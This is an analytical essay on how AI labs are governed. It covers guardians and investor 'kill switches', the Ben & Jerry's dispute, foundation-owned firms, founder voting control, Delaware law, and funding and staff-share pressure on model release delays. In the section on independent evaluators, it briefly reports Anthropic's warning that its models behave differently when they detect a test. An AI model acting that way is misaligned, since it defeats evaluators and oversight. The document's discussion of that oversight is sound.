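Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff all press for profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, add that guardians may do too much. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Guardians answer to no one. They choose their own successors, and a company cannot pay them for results because nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity.
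2. People who answer to no one, and who do not bear the cost of their decisions, will sometimes make very expensive mistakes.
3. Investors, staff and business partners then fight back, and the mission ends up worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.
4. Investors therefore need a way to remove guardians who go too far.

Fried and Reiter call this removal mechanism a "kill switch", referring to the clause that let a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders change its trust without the trustees' consent. They use "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also defeat their own mission, which they think has happened at two of the three companies that have had independent guardians.

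The conclusion is aimed more at investors than at the public. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with irremovable guardians at OpenAI. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

### Ben & Jerry's

Their main case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978 and ran partly to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it.

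To win the deal for Ben & Jerry's, Unilever accepted an unusual board for the company. Unilever appointed two of the 11 directors. The other nine elected one another and could be removed only at their own request as a group. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage that integrity.

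For two decades Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

The board and Unilever came into open conflict over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in those territories were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had insisted on this despite Unilever's objections. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that statement. It would have been hard for Ben & Jerry's to leave the territories without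 leaving Israel, because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's main fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, as did consumers in Israel and investors in the United States. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, joined Unilever's board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement two months later.

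The directors' attempt to end the sales led to a settlement between Unilever and Zinger in June 2022. Unilever gave Zinger the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

The board sued Unilever the next month, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or to benefit the farmers who grow them. But Unilever rejected Mittal's choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging among other things that Unilever had not kept its promise on the almonds, which Unilever denied.

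Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in December 2025. Magnum retroactively limited directors to nine years of service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

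### What the case supports

Ben & Jerry's is good evidence for the premise about backlash. The owner used its money, lawyers and control of daily operations against the guardians, who ended up without the policy they wanted or their seats. The case also shows how far guardians can stretch a mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the merger documents described a "nonpartisan" mission, with priorities such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a cattle growth hormone. A mission to benefit humanity would be much easier to stretch.

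The evidence on cost is weaker. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, and the headline they cite for the fall in its shares attributes it to rising commodity prices. The headline they cite for Jope's departure mentions Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", a failed bid for a drug company's consumer business. The boycott surely cost Unilever money, but nobody can say how much of the $10 billion was due to it. The directors also won the almond agreement, which is worth at least $20 million to their cause if the company honours it.

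Magnum's removal of the directors also complicates the argument, because Magnum did it without a kill switch. Fried and Reiter respond that the removal may prove illegal, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years as the damage grew.

### Three cases and two readings of OpenAI

Fried and Reiter could find only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. They leave out Patagonia, Mozilla and Bosch, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies but have no outside investors. Of the three, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both companies had a crisis. That is a striking record, but if each such company had only an even chance of a crisis, both would still have one a quarter of the time. There is also no comparison group. Fried and Reiter plausibly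 doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis, but such directors start ruinous fights too.

OpenAI is the more relevant case but also the more doubtful one. Fried and Reiter believe that the directors fired Altman at least partly over safety, and that the firing made OpenAI less safe because the directors and several safety-minded researchers then left. They concede that the motive may have been different. If the main cause was lost trust in Altman, as most of the evidence suggests, the directors were doing what any board should do when it cannot believe its chief executive, though they did it badly.

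The crisis also does little to support the case for a kill switch, because the staff's threat to leave brought Altman back without one. A switch would have helped investors mainly if fear of it had stopped the directors from acting at all.

Guardians can also act without a backlash. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee met no pushback over the two delays it formally requested, according to its chair. Guardians who can request delays may have less need to take much larger steps, such as dismissing a chief executive or boycotting a country.

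### When investors would use the switch

The more serious objection is that investors could use a kill switch to remove guardians when the public most needs them. Investors would be unlikely to do so over the four-month delay, which costs them 0.6% of the company's value. Suppose instead that the reviewers put the chance of disaster at 10% and want two years to fix the model. Waiting costs $24 billion and saves the company an average of $10 billion, so stockholders lose $14 billion, while the world as a whole gains $76 billion. The guardians are now far more valuable to the public, but investors have more reason to remove them because their loss is nearly five times as large.

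Fried and Reiter reply that most stockholders would not want to remove guardians when humanity was really at risk, and that those who did would fear public anger or government intervention. They expect investors to use the kill switch only against guardians who are plainly unreasonable. That works if everyone agrees on the danger, but investors who think the risk is 0.2% will sincerely regard a two-year delay as unreasonable, and no accepted measurement could prove them wrong. Even if no one uses the switch, trustees who want to keep their positions may never propose the delay. Fried and Reiter accept part of this, writing that a kill switch would "substantially degrade" guardians' ability to protect society.

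The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust meant the override as a compromise between directors who answer only to investors and untested trustees with unlimited power, so they planned for it to become harder to use over time. That plan makes sense if the trustees build a track record before the dangerous decisions arrive, but Anthropic was already a leading lab while the trust was still filling its board seats.

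Fried and Reiter expect future companies with guardians to copy Anthropic's switch, but they were describing the version that existed before the listing. The current version protects outside investors only when the founders side with them.

### Companies that foundations own

In northern Europe, foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. Foundation boards choose their own members, and public investors cannot replace them. These companies are not in trouble, which suggests that a controlling board can be independent of investors without causing disaster.

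*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, summarises research by Henry Hansmann, Steen Thomsen and others that found foundation-owned companies relatively successful financially. The research also suggests that foundations resist short-term pressure for profit better than other owners. Foundation-owned companies do better when the foundation's board is separate from the company's managers and its members think of themselves as the company's "virtual owners".

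Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fits that description well. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its managers, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners.

As Fried and Reiter explain, the comparison has a limit. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research, diabetes hospitals and humanitarian causes. The Hershey Trust, which holds roughly 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker, needs dividends to run a school. These guardians want the company to make money, just as other investors do. Their success counts against the idea that irremovable guardians are bound to be reckless, but it does not show how such guardians would behave if their mission required the company to give up $3 billion.

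Together, the cases suggest that the danger comes from combining irremovable guardians with a mission that conflicts with profit. Fried and Reiter would probably agree. An AI lab that takes safety seriously cannot avoid that combination, but it can limit the conflict by specifying precisely what its guardians may stop and on what grounds.

### Drift toward profit

The Harvard chapter raises the concern that guardians may give in. It uses the idea of "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how a listed company can abandon its social aims even when most of its stockholders share them.

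Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting. A stockholder with 100 shares might give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution. But 100 shares will almost never decide the outcome, so the stockholder accepts the offer, as does everyone else. Directors who expect this adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep the bidder away, and many also wrongly believe that the law requires them to.

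Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's mission with charter terms, shares with unequal voting rights or a board like a foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these, but according to the chapter, the two companies' guardians are still exposed to pressure from employees and suppliers who also hold stock.

The chapter proposes paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. But someone has to measure safety, and a danger may appear long after the shares have paid out. The chapter suggests that an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judge whether the goals are met, which would give the guardians some influence over staff without a conflict on the board. It also proposes a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps its social promises, but few investors would buy one. The chapter concludes that governments should not rely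 on company structure to control catastrophic risks.

The same board can do too little, as this account predicts, and too much, as Fried and Reiter's predicts. Guardians whose only power is drastic will tolerate a great deal before they use it.

### Evaluators who inform the guardians

Guardians of either kind need to know what is happening inside the company. Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's structure can protect its promise to the public but cannot fulfil it alone. He thinks the company is good at writing rules and explaining its decisions but weak at monitoring. He notes that in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic warns that its models behave differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every use. He therefore looks to independent evaluators.

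Evaluators have no vote, but they could supply expertise many guardians lack, such as the ability to judge whether the reviewers' 1% estimate is sound.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) treats expertise and independence as separate requirements, and says evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially. It announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. The independence of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less clear because Anthropic pays it. The fee does not necessarily make such a large firm dependent, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will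 produce meaningful oversight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic's trustees have a right to request information from the company, so they could ask to see the redacted evidence.

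## Founder control and shareholders who want more caution

Outside investors cannot remove the founders who control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, just as they could not remove OpenAI's directors in 2023. But these founders own billions of dollars of stock in their companies, and nobody appointed them to guard a mission or put safety first. They have enough votes to accept or refuse the four-month delay, whatever other stockholders want.

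### Ten votes a share

A company with super-voting shares sells stock with one vote per share, or none, to the public, while the founders keep stock that usually has ten votes per share. Supporters say this lets founders pursue a long-term vision, and critics say it makes them less accountable, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX was considering the structure. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

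Larry Page held 27.4% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026 and Sergey Brin held 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet can raise money without reducing their voting power much. In its 2026 share offering documents, it estimated that its shares with ten votes each would carry 58.83% of the votes after the offering.

In April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13.5% of Meta's shares but 60.8% of its votes, according to Meta's proxy statement. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B* reported that Elon Musk expected to keep about 82% of SpaceX's votes after its listing. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, complained to SpaceX that holders of its shares with ten votes each could elect 51% of the directors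 as long as even one of those shares existed.

### What a controller may do

A controller can replace directors and block any merger or charter change that other stockholders want. Directors who released or withheld a model on a controller's orders, while believing this would harm the company, would breach their own duty. Zuckerberg and Musk rarely need to give orders to a board, because they are also chief executives.

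SpaceX gives its founder more control than the other two do. Only the holders of its ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and he owns most of those shares. SpaceX's directors therefore lack the legal right that OpenAI's directors used to dismiss Sam Altman, who was later reinstated. They could not insist on a delay if Musk opposed it.

Alphabet's chief executive is Sundar Pichai, and the founders exercise their formal power through the board. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone. If Page wanted to replace the directors for supporting a delay and Brin disagreed, the other stockholders, who hold 47.3% of the votes, would decide.

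Controlling shareholders owe fiduciary duties of their own when they use their power over the company, and courts look most closely at deals in which they are on both sides. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was such a deal, because Musk controlled both companies. A decision about when to release a model usually isn't, because the founder gains or loses in proportion to the other shareholders.

### Accepting a delay or refusing one

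Suppose a founder owns 13.5% of the $500 billion company and holds most of the votes. The $3 billion cost of the delay reduces the founder's $67.5 billion stake by $405 million, and the other shareholders cannot outvote the founder at the next board election. Founders have accepted much larger losses for projects they believed in. Meta's Reality Labs division, which develops virtual reality, lost $13.7 billion in 2022, more than three times the $4 billion of earnings at stake in the example. Meta's share price fell by nearly two-thirds that year. Zuckerberg cut jobs across the company but kept the division.

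The same votes protect a founder who refuses to be cautious. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a stockholder made allegations about Meta that the court had to assume were true at that stage. The stockholder alleged that internal reports found Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, but that Meta took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. Zuckerberg also allegedly refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced misinformation and anger but also lowered how much people used the site. In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, while its board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety.

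Founder control makes the decision to wait or release depend on one or two people's view of the risk, so it does not consistently push a company toward speed or caution.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind, their London AI lab, to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

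One option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google would have kept funding the lab in return for rights to its technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting DeepMind the independence it wanted. In 2023 it merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with after selling the company to Google. The lab lost about £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google's money and computers, and Google had no legal reason to give up a company it owned. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a better position in 2025 because it had controlled the business before investors arrived. Two attorneys general could also go to court to protect that control, while no public official had a similar claim over DeepMind.

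If reviewers at Google DeepMind asked today for a four-month delay, Hassabis, who still leads the lab, could argue for it. Pichai could overrule him, and the board could overrule Pichai.

### Delaware's 2025 law on controllers

Stockholders who cannot outvote a controller can still sue, but Delaware made this harder in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the law to worry over decisions such as a 2024 ruling on the dating company Match Group. That ruling subjected a wide range of controllers' deals to a full fairness review unless both an independent committee and the outside stockholders had approved them.

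Under SB 21, one of those approvals is normally enough, except when the controller is buying out the other stockholders. A controller who meets the conditions is safe from both damages and court orders (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The law counts a person as a controller if they have a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes as well as power over management. Neither Page nor Brin has a third of the votes, so a plaintiff would have to prove that they act together under some agreement or understanding.

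Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controller. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports his argument that SB 21 unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and eliminated existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the constitutional challenge on February 27, 2026. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, places the ruling among several steps that protect Delaware's reputation with business while companies threaten to leave the state.

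The limits on access to company records matter more for safety disputes than the new rules on controllers' deals, which would seldom affect one. Stockholders could previously obtain executives' emails in some cases, and those who sued Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX had more than 600,000 pages of company documents. SB 21 generally limits stockholders to formal records, such as board minutes and the material that directors received. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) describes this as a limit on vexatious demands.

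A court can still order the company to produce other records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need. If a reviewer at the $500 billion company emailed a warning to the chief executive and nobody told the board, the stockholder would struggle to find the warning. An oversight claim would then fail for lack of evidence, even if the chief executive had hidden the warning from the board.

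### Why diversified owners might prefer to wait

Most large stockholders own small stakes in companies across almost the whole market, though the example so far has treated them as owning only this one. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify. A disaster caused by one company's model would also damage the banks, airlines and hospitals in their portfolios.

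In the example, $900 billion of the possible harm falls outside the company. Suppose the company's stockholders bear 40% of it, or $360 billion, through their other holdings. At a 1% risk, their expected loss from an immediate release is:

- $1 billion through the company itself
- $3.6 billion through their other investments

The total of $4.6 billion is more than the $4 billion cost of waiting, so these stockholders are $600 million better off if the company waits. An owner who holds only this company gains from delay when the chance of disaster is above 4%, while the diversified owners gain when it is above about 0.9%.

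The result depends on the stockholders' 40% share of the outside harm. At a 1% risk, waiting is better for them only if they bear at least a third of that harm. If they bore 20%, they would expect to lose $2.8 billion from release but would still prefer it to a delay. A third is a large share, since company profits are a much smaller part of the economy than wages, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would be deaths and injuries. A share that large is more plausible for a cyberattack that mainly hit large companies.

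Competition strengthens the case for waiting. If half of the $4 billion in lost earnings went to rivals the same stockholders owned, the delay would cost them only $2 billion. But the stockholders also own companies that would profit from using the model, and those companies would have to wait for it.

A founder like Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in one company, would bear almost none of these other losses. On financial grounds alone, such a founder would prefer to release at a 1% risk, while the diversified owners would prefer to wait. Founder control may therefore shut out investors with a stronger interest in caution.

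### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, asked the Court of Chancery to turn this argument into a legal duty. He reasoned that directors owe duties to stockholders, that prudent stockholders diversify, and that diversified investors do well when the whole economy does. He concluded that Meta's directors should have managed the company for the good of the economy. He also argued that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock, so they should have to prove that their decisions were fair.

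Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He considered the one-company view of directors' duties so basic that no Delaware decision had needed to state it: "Fish don't talk about water." Delaware Supreme Court precedents rested on that view, and a trial judge could not replace it. He also thought that McRitchie had merely rediscovered externalities, the costs a business imposes on other people, which lawmakers can address with regulation or taxes. McRitchie's rule would have required judges to decide whether a company's choices had harmed the economy.

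The ruling means that stockholders cannot sue the directors in the example for ignoring the $3.6 billion. It also makes it risky for an ordinary board to cite that figure as a reason for waiting, because the loss falls on its stockholders' other investments rather than on the company.

Laster pointed out that a company could write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, but Zuckerberg could block such a change at Meta on his own.

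### How outside stockholders vote on AI

Votes on stockholder proposals give some evidence of what investors want. Companies rarely report results by share class, so analysts estimate outside shareholders' support by subtracting the founders' votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that every ten-vote share opposed each stockholder proposal, and the blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, does the same for Zuckerberg's shares.

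| 2026 proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated outside support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
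| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The estimates are upper limits, because outside support was lower if some holders of ten-vote shares supported a proposal or did not vote. The data proposals had done about as well in 2025, with 12.3% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives the Meta figure. At Microsoft, where no founder dominates the vote, a similar proposal won more than a third of the votes in December 2024, which suggests that the estimates for Alphabet and Meta are reasonable.

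A sizeable minority of outside investors therefore wants more scrutiny of AI, but none of these proposals asked a company to delay a model. The data proposals concerned how companies obtain and use information, which raises privacy and copyright problems as well as safety ones. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed the data proposal at Alphabet. The proposal closest to catastrophic risk, on the audit committee's charter, won at most 11.5% of outside votes. Some investors may have thought it unnecessary, because Alphabet had created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it in opposing the proposal.

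Outside shareholders agree far more about the founders' power. By the same method, about 96% of outside votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta favoured proposals to end unequal voting rights, but both proposals failed.

Diversified investors have more reason to want caution than their votes on AI suggest. One explanation is that fund managers cast most of the votes but keep little of the benefit. A manager who handled all the diversified owners' money and charged 0.05% a year would earn only $300,000 a year in extra fees from the $600 million those owners would save by waiting. Studying a lab's safety tests well enough to challenge its chief executive could easily cost more than that.

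## Pressure through funding, computing contracts and staff shares

Investors who cannot win a vote or a lawsuit can still refuse to supply more money, and AI labs need a great deal of it. Labs also depend on suppliers that own stock in them and on staff whose savings are in company shares. Some of this influence comes from written rights, such as a contract that lets an investor pay less if the lab misses a target. The rest comes from expectations. For example, a chief executive may avoid a delay for fear of scaring off the next investor, even if no investor has mentioned it.

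### The next funding round

OpenAI is losing money and has to raise more. At the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the target. At that rate, four months of losses would total $18 billion, nearly the whole round, though some of the loss, such as pay in shares, uses no cash.

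The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so buying shares in that round would not give anyone a say over the company's next model. But executives trying to close the round have an obvious reason not to announce a four-month delay to the next product, since the same announcement would do much less damage a month after the money arrived.

### Money that depends on conditions

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. According to press reports, investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, before both deadlines, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share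 that December.

The SoftBank condition put $20 billion at stake, five times the revenue lost in the four-month delay, but it concerned OpenAI's ownership, not a model. SoftBank paid even though the nonprofit kept control, so it probably cared more about removing the caps on investors' profits than about ending that control. The deadline also helped people who wanted more caution, because it gave the two attorneys general more leverage to bargain for safety terms.

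A condition tied to revenue would affect a release more directly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google agreed in March 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further funding on request. Google may defer part of it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Rijo, who also read the contracts, puts the amount Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay would make it miss one. A twelve-month test would count all $4 billion that the example company gives up by waiting.

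Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments. These depend on milestones for computing capacity, so a late model would not delay them. Anthropic received some other conditional funding in cash when it listed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google and the chip maker AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time, which counted toward the funding they had already promised.

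### Suppliers that own shares

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025. For the next nine months, OpenAI had to let Microsoft match any rival's offer for new capacity. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it.

The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right to match other offers, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy computing power elsewhere. It also extended Microsoft's licence to 2032, including models built after AGI, and required an independent panel to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer cut off the licence by its own decision. Neither this agreement nor the earlier one is known to have given Microsoft a veto over releases. The closest thing to a veto was the joint safety board that reviewed GPT-4, which could slow a release but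 not speed it up.

Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power, own its shares, offer its models to their cloud customers and develop competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

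| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Supplier's written rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Pays up to $15 billion more only as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | May defer some funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Lends up to $42 billion for the rent, at 9% interest, or 13% during a breach |
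| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | May cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice |

SpaceX's right to cancel is the most threatening, because SpaceX is a direct competitor and can cancel even if Anthropic has not missed a target. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, and would struggle to replace that capacity in 90 days.

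Amazon and Google have little reason to hurry a release. Anthropic must pay them the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers. If Amazon owned 14.6% of the example company, it would bear $438 million of the delay's $3 billion cost but still collect its computing fees. Google would bear about $402 million, but its own Gemini models might win some of the waiting customers.

Zinner cautions that suppliers' rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Managers may only expect such pressure, but that expectation is reasonable when they rely on the same few companies for computers, capital and nearly half of their sales.

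### Anthropic's computing bills

Anthropic has agreed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. An earlier filing put the total at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

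Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend on computing. At the end of June, it had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments, which would also give it income during a delay.

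For now, Anthropic's reserves could easily cover a temporary loss of revenue. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Anthropic estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the share sales, for a total of roughly $250 billion. If every customer stopped paying for four months, the computing bills would use about $24 billion of that. If the bills due from late 2027 to 2030 were spread evenly, the reserves could pay for all the computing until early 2029 without any revenue, but not for salaries and other costs as well.

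Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. But Williams also thinks that, in the longer term, Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

### How much cash the four-month delay requires

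A less wealthy lab could run out of money while it waited. Suppose that the $500 billion company has these finances:

- Its existing models bring in $3 billion a month.
- Its computing contracts cost $4 billion a month, and it cannot cancel them.
- Salaries and other costs come to $500 million a month.
- The new model would add $1 billion a month from the day of release.
- The company cannot borrow or sell shares during the four months.

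| Decision | Cash needed to last four months |
| --- | --- |
| Release at once | $2 billion |
| Wait, with existing sales steady | $6 billion |
| Wait, with existing sales falling 10% a month | $8.7 billion |
| Wait, with the same fall in sales and a lender that requires a $5 billion minimum balance | $13.7 billion |

A company with $5 billion in cash would survive if it released the model but would run out of money in the last month of the delay if it waited. A company with $50 billion could treat the delay as an ordinary expense.

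The result depends most on the assumption that the company cannot raise money. A $500 billion company could normally raise the missing $4 billion by selling less than 1% of its shares. It would fail only if investors refused to buy at any reasonable price, which they might do if the delay convinced them that the company could no longer compete. For most large labs, then, the risk of insolvency depends on what investors will believe, which managers must guess before they decide.

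### Staff whose wealth is in company stock

Employees who own shares have the same financial interest as other stockholders. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, just before a planned share sale, showed how much this interest can matter when the whole company is at risk. A delay puts much less at risk, but it can cost staff more if it comes at a bad time.

After a listing, lock-up agreements usually bar employees and early investors from selling for a set period. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) lists the end of Anthropic's lock-ups among the events that could push the share price down. An engineer at the example company who owns $2 million of shares and can sell them in a month would lose $200,000 if the company announced the delay now and the price fell by 10%. The engineer has no right to object, but the reviewers who ask for the delay know that they and hundreds of colleagues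 are in the same position.

Some companies have also used shares to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested equity (the stake an employee has already earned) of departing staff who refused to promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the clause and said it had never enforced it. No one knows how many other departing staff signed and kept quiet.

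Charitable gifts partly weaken the link between a delay and personal wealth. Anthropic matches donations by its staff, and Rijo reports that the programme led to $2 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026. An employee who has pledged shares to a charity no longer gains from them personally, but may still worry that a lower share price would leave less money for the cause.

### Quarterly results and the share price

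A listed company in the United States must publish its results every quarter. Investors have a legal right to accurate figures but not to growth, and the company does not have to forecast its revenue. The pressure to grow comes from analysts and fund managers, who make their own forecasts, and investors sell when a company misses them. If the share price falls by 10%, the company has to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount or to give its staff stock of the same value.

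Anthropic's share price has moved far more than the delay in the example would justify. The company sold its shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, then closed at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 2, Moadel reported that the shares had rallied 34% in a week.

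The $3 billion cost of the example delay would be undetectable among such movements, but investors might also read the delay as a sign that the lab had technical trouble or would delay later models too. A 10% fall on that suspicion would wipe out $50 billion of market value. An executive would have to weigh that possibility without any reliable way to estimate it.

Anthropic's investors have so far tolerated weak results. On November 2 the company disclosed that it had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice. Less than two weeks later, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 1,127 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). However, the loss came from growth, and investors might be less patient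 with one caused by caution.

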